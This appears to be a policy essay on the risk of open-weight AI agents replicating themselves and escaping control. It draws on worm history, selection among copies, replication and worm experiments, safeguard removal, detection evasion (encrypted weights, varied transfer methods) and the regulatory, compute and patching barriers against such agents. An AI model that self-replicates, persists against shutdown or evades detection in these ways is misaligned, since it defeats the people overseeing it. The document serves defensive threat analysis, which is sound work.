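The evidence on avoiding shutdown has hardly changed. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems had been shown to persist only in certain laboratory settings and still could not operate autonomously for sustained periods. METR's report in May found that agents inside AI companies could not keep an unauthorised deployment going once people investigated. Nobody was trying to remove the copies in the main replication experiments, so researchers have measured something like s several times but can still only guess at d for AI agents.

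### What worms and botnets did

The best available guide to d is the history of ordinary worms and of botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines directed by a controller.

| | How fast it grew | What stopped it or cut it back |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in about ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic; owners restarted and patched their machines |
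| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of machines within months | A coalition took over the web addresses from which it fetched instructions |
| Mirai, 2016 | Nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours, about 600,000 at its peak | Restarting a device cleared it, but it could catch Mirai again unless the owner changed the password |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of machines within days | A researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before running; owners installed a patch |

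The Slammer figures come from David Moore and colleagues, and those for Mirai from Manos Antonakakis and colleagues. Hadi Asghari and colleagues studied Conficker six years after defenders had cut it off from its makers. Nearly a million machines were still infected, although the makers had abandoned them, and national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. If Conficker peaked at ten million machines, that is a net decline of only about 0.1 per cent a day, and almost any working replicator would spread against a takedown rate that low.

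Large worms nonetheless became rarer. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, recalls that early worms could reach 10% or more of the internet's machines within hours. He says they declined because spies and criminals found better uses for a good software flaw than an easily noticed worm, operating systems became harder to exploit, owners patched sooner, defenders learned to work together to stop outbreaks, and the machines on the internet became less alike. He concluded that AI replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could then find and exploit flaws by itself. Models can now do that, but most of his reasons still apply.

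Variety among machines protects much less against an AI worm than against a conventional one. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so a machine with different software or the right patch is safe. The Toronto worm worked out an attack for each target. By reading published advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. WannaCry and NotPetya, another worm from 2017, both used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. A worm that could use a new flaw within days would find far more machines still unpatched.

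In other respects an AI worm is worse off than an ordinary worm. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, while a compressed 8-billion-parameter model is about ten million times as large. Slammer also doubled some 30,000 times as fast as the population in the worked example. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target and took about five days to reach half of a small network. That delay gives defenders time to notice, though faster chips and more efficient models will shorten it. An AI worm also needs machines with enough memory and suitable chips, so K is far below the number of machines that an ordinary worm can use.

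The Toronto researchers' worm partly got around the shortage of chips. Copies on weak machines passed their reasoning to copies on machines with graphics chips, and if one of those machines went down, its work moved to another. The weak machines could not plan anything if defenders found and disabled every machine with a graphics chip. The test network had only five, though finding them all would be harder on a larger network. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm.

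Taking over a botnet's source of instructions leaves its infected machines mostly inactive, which is why the million machines still infected with Conficker did so little. This would not work on a full copy of an agent, because the copy carries its own decision-making. A million abandoned machines that could each still plan and attack would be a much bigger problem.

### Selection among the copies

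The agents still running after a year will be the ones that were good at surviving and spreading, whatever their operators first told them to do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the standard conditions for natural selection to AI agents. Members of the population must differ and pass on their differences, and those differences must affect how many successors they leave.

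Selection can begin with very little variation. A population of agents might be told to send part of their income to their developer. If one copy in a thousand has lost that instruction from its notes, it might spend everything on new machines instead. If this raises its growth rate by 0.03 a day, such copies and their descendants will make up half the population after 230 days, or after 69 days if the advantage is 0.1 a day. This can happen without any agent wanting independence, even if every copy has the same weights.

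Copies with identical weights still behave differently from run to run because models generate text partly at random, but a lucky choice is lost unless something records it and passes it on. Lasting differences are in the text and code around the model, such as its instructions, accumulated notes and harness. The Toronto worm, for example, sometimes changed its own code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself there. Agents can also switch to another model or fine-tune the one they have, and operators will launch different versions from the start.

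A population needs new variants to keep adapting, because selection can only favour versions that already exist. AI agents could produce useful variants much faster than living things do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants from the inheritance of learned improvements, which it calls Lamarckian after the biologist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. The notes that small models left for their successors in Zhou and Freeman's experiment are a simple example of such inheritance. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says that AI could also improve by design rather than through random mutation.

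Defenders would also affect which copies survive. If they sensibly remove the noisiest and most harmful copies first, the survivors will tend to be quiet and do little damage. A fictional offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027* describes this outcome, with about 100,000 rogue copies by November 2026, of which 70 per cent just earn money and 3 per cent pursue destructive goals. The numbers are invented, and nobody has reported anything like that population. The reasoning about which copies survive is plausible, but the survivors could also be quiet because they have become good at hiding.

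Biologists and philosophers disagree about how close this is. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry compare today's AI to domesticated animals. Developers keep the models that are obedient and useful, so selection need not produce selfishness. Boudry accepts that AI systems that went feral and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. He argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger depends on which traits selection favors and whether people decide which systems get copied.

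Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because developers judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. They also point to the recent copying experiments, but concede that the ability to self-copy did not evolve. Boudry's argument is persuasive for models inside a company but weaker for open-weight agents, because the developer gives up control over reproduction when it publishes the weights. Those agents remain domesticated because, so far, their operators nearly always decide when to start another copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that there is still no agreed measure of when a deployment has become able to evolve, so a loss of that operator control could easily go unnoticed.

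### From persistence to loss of control

Persistence only requires that some copies keep running. A few hundred agents on neglected machines could persist for years without anyone noticing or caring. An enthusiast or a criminal might have started them, but they could also be agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of such agents, which go on using resources and taking actions that outsiders can still trace to the organisation.

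To become a nuisance, the agents need to be numerous or active enough to burden other people, by sending spam, running up electricity bills or breaking into machines faster than owners can clean them. Botnets already do this, so it would take no new ability. An AI population would be a worse nuisance mainly because it could change its methods when defenders blocked the old ones.

Large-scale damage depends less on how many copies of the agents exist than on which machines they reach and what they do there. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017 by destroying data at companies that depended on their computers, though it had no intelligence and no need to persist. Agents that run on stolen chips have a reason not to wreck the machines they use. The most damaging agents would probably be those that a person launched to do harm, or those that pursued a task with no regard for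 the consequences. They would need access to important systems and the skill to defeat better defences than the experiments included.

Loss of human control is much more demanding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would probably require agents to carry out complex plans over long periods and keep running despite attempts at shutdown, for example by deterring people from trying to regain control. A population of agents could also become too expensive to remove. In the *AI 2027* offshoot, governments could eliminate the rogue agents only by closing most data centres, which they cannot afford. Agents with 10,000 H100-equivalents would not be in that position. They would have a tenth of the 100,000 chips assumed earlier for one leading laboratory, and the laboratories and governments hunting them would have stronger models.

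Air and colleagues warn that once agents begin to spread there is "no single off switch". This is true of a population of full copies, and it makes removal slow and costly. But the Conficker worm has no single off switch either, and nobody would say it took control from people. A persistent population would become far more dangerous if its members later gained new abilities.

### How the three processes could reinforce one another

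Qu and colleagues describe an agent that saves until it can afford another machine and then copies itself, so its spawn rate is its daily surplus divided by the cost of setting up a successor. The blogging agent on a $1-an-hour chip had at best $4.57 a day to spare. If a new copy needs two weeks' rent in reserve, or $336, the spawn rate is 0.0136 a day, and each copy has to last 74 days for the population to hold its size. With a surplus of $50 a day, a copy would need to last only about a week. A population of agents that earned its money honestly would therefore grow very slowly unless it earned much more than current examples suggest. Fraud and hacking are faster ways to get money and machines, but they also attract the people who would shut the agents down.

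Copying makes income safer, since the loss of one account or server no longer ends the business. It also lets agents try many strategies at once and share the ones that work. But copies compete for the same customers, so the surplus per copy shrinks as the population grows, and the spawn rate falls with it even when machines are plentiful.

Self-improvement matters most to a population near break-even. In the example where copies last four days, the population shrinks at a spawn rate of 0.231, but it would grow if that rate rose by a tenth, to 0.254. A better harness might raise the rate that much, and so might a new open-weight model that fits on the same machines, which every copy could download within days. A population that had been shrinking for months could then start to grow again without having discovered anything itself. Defenders could use the same model to find and fix flaws, but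 the owners of neglected machines are the least likely to do so.

The processes also compete. Computing power that an agent uses for fine-tuning is not available for earning money or hacking. A faulty update that spreads to every copy could end the population, so a cautious agent would test changes on a few copies first and adapt more slowly.

A small population also gains little research ability from growing. The weak machines that are easiest to take over add almost nothing to the computing power available for experiments, and even 10,000 H100-equivalents spread over thousands of hijacked computers could not work together like the same chips in a data centre. The three processes could most plausibly reinforce each other through modest changes that help agents survive, such as more efficient inference, attacks that are harder to detect and better notes. These changes could be enough to make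 a shrinking population grow.

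## Barriers that people can build

A shortage of suitable machines and paying customers would hold back an unsupervised agent even if nobody tried to stop it. Premise 5 also requires that no deliberate barrier would hold it back. Before a model's weights are public, its developer can withhold them, and a government can require the developer to withhold them. After release, only barriers that don't depend on controlling the weights can work.

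### Delaying and testing a release

A developer can reverse every step in releasing a model except publishing its weights. In a staged release, the developer takes the reversible steps first. It tests the model internally, lets selected outsiders use a copy on its own servers, then sells access to everyone. It publishes the weights only if nothing alarming has turned up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can keep the risks under control.

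Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week delay in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, though they failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is not surprising, since no known training method makes refusals hold once people have the weights. For the same reason, a longer delay would probably not have changed the result much. A delay is useful because it gives other people time to fix their software.

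Because anyone can remove a public model's safeguards, a developer deciding whether to publish should test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. To test replication, developers would fine-tune the model for the task, give it a good harness and see whether it could install itself on defended machines. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the British research organisation GovAI, gives a reason for such tests. GovAI asked experts how the risk in 2026 would change if the AI capability behind these worms became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk.

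Staged release limits only the developers who choose it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Developers of closed models can also try to slow competitors who release open ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite, describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October against large-scale distillation. Anthropic stopped users from editing a model's earlier reasoning, limited or banned suspicious accounts, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says this cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, but it also warned that copying would move to less protected services unless other companies did the same. They do not affect data that competitors already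 have, and distillation explains only part of how open models catch up. The measures may lengthen open models' lag somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Replication and the companies' safety rules

Several developers have published rules for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a set level of ability, and autonomous replication was originally one of the abilities that triggered them. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in October 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in February 2026. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, when it moved replication from the abilities it tracks, which can delay a release,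 to those it only researches.

The companies have explained their general approach better than this change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the thresholds it kept, on weapons and AI research, as covering the most pressing catastrophic risks. It bases that choice on commissioned research and on talks with experts, forecasters and other companies. The checkpoint in that version is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic planned to treat this as an early sign of other abilities that might need attention, and gave replication as its example. Anthropic seems to reason that a model able to replicate would already have passed this more general test.

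OpenAI's framework tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Its research categories, which include replication, are areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet those criteria. The framework does not explain in detail which criteria replication fails to meet.

Anthropic (2026) calls the February version a comprehensive rewrite, built around published safety goals and reports on the risk from all its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of the rewrite as a whole, but it doesn't address replication.

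There is a reasonable case for the change. METR also gave rogue replication lower priority, because a model that can copy itself is still far from causing a catastrophe. A closed model must also obtain its own weights before it can copy itself, which a company's ordinary security should make hard. But the ability to replicate has not arrived together with general research ability. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through servers in four countries, although it is far weaker than the models that do research at the large laboratories. A threshold set at the level of an entry-level AI researcher would have missed it.

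Restoring the old threshold would make little difference to open-weight models, because most of the companies that publish the strongest ones are not bound by Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules. It might still affect these models indirectly. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

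### The law in Europe, the United States and China

The EU has the most developed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model with public weights and a free licence is exempt from the first two duties unless it poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

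A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks these providers should always assess. Özcan and colleagues report that it applies to both open and closed models. Because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations lets some strong models through. Kimi K2.5 was only five months behind the frontier, but Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would keep the exemption unless the European Commission designated it individually. Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, because it uses 104 billion parameters per token and would have reached 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount of training for a large model. As training becomes more efficient,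 a fixed threshold will let more capable models through.

These duties mostly do not cover people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but this does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

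In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models. The department exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time, and it stopped enforcing the whole rule in May. A direct ban on publication would also face a constitutional problem, since American courts have treated computer code as speech.

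The current federal scheme also leaves out open models. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, it rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, and the administration had not published the details by October. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the order lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Submission is voluntary. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the plan would exempt open models. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that this includes Chinese ones. The government would therefore skip the models that developers can't withdraw after release, although Xinhua notes that it might extend the review if open models made a leap in ability.

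The administration argued for months about whether to ban Chinese models. Most of the proposals involved the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to deal with. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" that some Chinese companies would be added. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described milder options, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases. A ban was still under consideration in late August, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*. In September, Lawfare added two more possibilities, sanctions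 and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

None of this had led to a ban or a listing by mid-October, according to Zhou's newsletter article. Two bills would stop government bodies from using Chinese models. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially based on the restricted models through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This provision is a sensible attempt to prevent relabelling, but it applies to military purchasing and had not become law.

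A full ban would probably have done little to prevent a runaway AI agent. It would have made Chinese models harder for American businesses to use and perhaps reduced the developers' income, but someone planning to release an unsupervised agent could have kept using the model files already on their computer. Making hosts liable might even have been counterproductive if it had led people to run models at home, where no hosting company could notice what the models were doing.

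China could do more, because its companies publish most of the best open-weight models. According to Özcan and colleagues, its 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models but mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. These restrictions would mainly affect models not yet released.

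### Chips, clouds and payments

Published weights are useless without computing power. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since few companies make them and most of the largest clusters belong to companies that governments can regulate.

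Governments have focused mainly on monitoring large training runs. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A similar rule would reveal someone trying to train a frontier model in secret. But an agent running a downloaded model on one data-centre chip would go unreported, because it would need about 7,900 years to perform that many operations. Even a population of agents using 10,000 such chips could rent them from 100 different providers. Each provider would then have a customer renting 100 chips for $7,200 a day, which is not unusual for an AI company.

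Identity checks on customers would cover smaller users. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. These checks would make it harder for an agent to rent a server in its own name and would help investigators trace an agent to whoever started it. They would not stop an agent that has a human helper or moves to a seller in a country without such rules. They also would not stop an agent from using hijacked machines, because the owners have already passed the check.

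These checks work best against the strongest models. An agent that needs eight B300 chips for Kimi K3 can choose from far fewer sellers than one that needs a gaming card, and its bill of about $35,000 a month gives a seller more reason to ask questions. Sellers would have to share information about customers they reject, or the agent could try another seller.

Companies that host models can watch for misuse directly, but an experiment by Epoch AI suggests they are not doing so reliably. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used hosted versions of GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers. They described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. Neither the hosting companies nor Z.ai refused any request, and none of the requests triggered a safeguard. Telling attackers from honest security testers is difficult,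 so a stricter host would also turn away some legitimate customers.

Payment controls could make it harder for agents to fund themselves. Banks and most large cryptocurrency exchanges already check identities, and the companies behind the main dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. An agent can hold a currency that no company controls, but fewer sellers may accept it. This makes the rules at a few intermediaries very important. Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, one of the sellers that take cryptocurrency. If Stripe tightened OpenRouter's checks, agents without a legal identity would lose a convenient supplier. Payment controls would not affect an agent that steals its computing power and doesn't need to buy anything.

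### Where control of computing stops

Anthropic's experiment with television boxes shows the limit of chip controls. No government could track everyone who spends about $825 on 15 such boxes, and an agent that hijacks them does not need to buy any.

But the 15 boxes together produced only about a million tokens a month, which Z.ai sells for $0.50 with its GLM-5.3-Flash model. A single run of AISI's simulated attack on a company network used 100 million tokens. Even if the model wrote only 1 per cent of those and read the rest, the boxes would need a month for the writing alone. Two million hijacked devices working in groups of 15 at the same speed would produce about 133 billion tokens a month, which Z.ai would sell for roughly $67,000.

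Controls that drove agents out of data centres would still be worth having, because an agent that had to run on television boxes would be so slow that defenders would have far more time to respond. This advantage will shrink as small models become faster and more capable, and it does not apply to agents on gaming computers, which are powerful and common.

The weak devices also don't have to run the model themselves if they can pass that work to hijacked machines with graphics chips, as those in the worm experiment at CleverHans Lab did. A regulator who could see every rented chip would still miss a network like that. The machines' owners and manufacturers are the ones who could do something about it.

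Some governments have started to regulate companies that sell connected devices. Since April 2024, a British law has banned the sale of connected devices with universal default passwords. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings and security updates from December 2027. The simulated devices in Anthropic's replication test accepted commands without any login, which is the kind of fault these rules are meant to remove. The rules will not fix devices already in people's homes, and sellers of cheap unbranded devices may ignore them. Still, this barrier applies no matter who has the model weights, and it also protects people from ordinary malware.

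### Finding and removing copies

Sites that host models can delete files. That would inconvenience new users and agents that copy themselves by downloading weights from Hugging Face, as a minority of the successful agents did in Palisade's experiments. But people reupload models stripped of their safeguards, and an agent with a full copy of its own weights can copy those without downloading anything. Deletion works best in the first hours after someone publishes a file, before others have copied it.

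A full copy leaves many traces on its host. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips, new software for running models, and scans of the surrounding network. Any of these would be a clear sign of trouble on a television box, but most are normal on a server that a company uses for AI. The agents also used four ways to transfer the weights and arranged their files differently each time, so a defender could not look for one fixed pattern.

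Speed is another difficulty. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. Suppose defenders find and remove half of all copies within ten days and half of the rest in the next ten. The number of copies will still grow if it would otherwise double in less than ten days. If it would otherwise double every three days, defenders have to remove half the copies within three days to stop the growth.

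The ten-day figure comes from intrusions by people, and it is an average across companies with very different security. A public alarm about a spreading agent would speed up the search. The weights of a known model are a huge file with known contents, so antivirus software could look for that file on machines where nobody has installed an AI model. An agent could encrypt or convert its weights to avoid detection, but it would have to decrypt them in memory to run.

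A coordinated takedown would need people who can find copies and have the right to act against them. Full copies have no controller to seize, so defenders would have to clean machines one at a time or persuade internet providers to disconnect those machines. Most of the technical tools exist, but people would have to agree in advance who may enter a stranger's computer, how companies report infections across borders, and who pays when a clean-up breaks something.

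### The defenders' head start

Defenders usually have access to stronger models than people who rely on open weights. If they use this lead well, they can fix a flaw before a freely available model can exploit it.

Anthropic has tried to arrange this. In April 2026, it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar strengths, came out about five months later. Developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

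The most lasting improvements may be in how software is designed, because a better model doesn't necessarily get past a design that prevents a whole class of attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one such class, which researchers had used several times to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had changed the browser's design to prevent all attacks of this type instead of fixing each case, and the AI models tried them without success.

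But fixing a bug can also reveal it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it sends the new version to users. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out what was wrong and attack anyone who still has the old version. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap.

Epoch tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and from then on it worked alone. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

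GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Ament and colleagues estimate that computing cost about $1,000 per version. They allowed the model 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. They spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably need more than $1,000 for the first success.

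To break into the newest versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine what a published fix revealed with a second flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla's developers had missed that flaw despite months of searching with a stronger model. They fixed it in the 27 October version, after Epoch told them about it. The repair should make later attacks harder, but a head start of several months does not guarantee that defenders find every flaw first.

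The attack failed against Google's Chrome browser, on which Epoch also spent about $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, since better prompts or a newer open model might succeed. The attack on Firefox was not enough for replication. Reading files can give an agent passwords and login cookies, which would help it take over accounts, but the agent would still need a machine to run its copy.

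Even the $1,000 attack would be useful only for a short time. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. If a fix becomes public a full week before it reaches users, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours has five to six and a half days left. Developers could shorten that time by keeping security fixes private until release, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This would not help forever, because models can also find a fix by comparing the old and new versions of the finished program. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret.

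Most software takes much longer than a browser to update. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. If they kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, a head start would let them fix the following shares of the flaws that already had a patch when it began.

| Head start | Share fixed by the end |
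|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16% |
| 3 months | 68% |
| 5 months | 85% |

The two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would therefore have made little difference by itself. The five months since Mythos Preview were much more useful, but 15 per cent of the flaws would still remain, and an agent needs only the machines that nobody has fixed. Defenders also had to spend part of those months finding the flaws and writing patches. On a neglected television box, the share of flaws fixed after five months may be close to zero.

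Defenders' early access to closed models gives them a head start, which protects browsers, large cloud services and other software that updates itself. It gives much less protection to the neglected machines where a population of agents would be most likely to survive. The head start also has to be renewed with every generation of models. It would disappear if open models caught up completely, or if closed developers stopped giving defenders early access.

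### The dispute over openness

Supporters of restricting open weights stress that nobody can undo a release. Özcan and colleagues, who write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models, according to Guancha.

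Supporters of openness reply that stopping one release rarely keeps an ability from the public, because another developer will soon publish something similar. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should count only the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other existing tools. By that measure, an open model slightly better than the last one adds little risk.

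However, small additions to the risk accumulate. Suppose the existing models create a 1 per cent chance of a runaway each year, and every new release adds half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the annual chance is 6 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues' measure is still the right one for judging a single developer's decision, which would achieve little by itself, but is less suitable for judging a rule that would apply to all developers.

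The case for openness is also about who controls AI, and the strongest recent evidence for it comes from closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. People who ran their own models were not affected. The department later reversed its decision, but Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust and notes that the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

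Mozilla makes the same argument with smaller users in mind. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to identify diseased cassava plants without a signal. Neither group needs a frontier model, so a rule limited to the most capable models could leave them unaffected, but both rely on a supply of models that nobody can withdraw.

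Open weights also allow outsiders to check what models can do. Palisade's researchers could study an agent that copied its own weights because they had access to those weights, and Epoch could test GLM-5.3 without asking for special permission. People who want restrictions rely heavily on this kind of evidence. Staged release could preserve some of it by giving weights to vetted researchers, but someone would have to choose those researchers, and a developer may not pick its harshest critics.

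Open models also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that it can help people secure their systems. A small company outside Project Glasswing can use it to search its own software for flaws. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. A team that ships updates every week may gain more than it loses, while the owner of an old router gains almost nothing.

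The arguments on both sides match commercial interests. According to Guancha, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, asked policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has also spoken in favour of American open models and warned that a formal regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours.

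The argument that release is irreversible is strong for the specific risk of a runaway, because a population of agents could keep using a published model for years. A ban by one country would still be a poor response. A limited delay for the most capable models would give up much less openness, but it would have to apply to every leading developer, and defenders would need access to the models in the meantime. At the patching rates above, organisations could use a three-month delay to fix about two-thirds of the flaws they already had patches for. The EU, the United States and China do not require such a delay.
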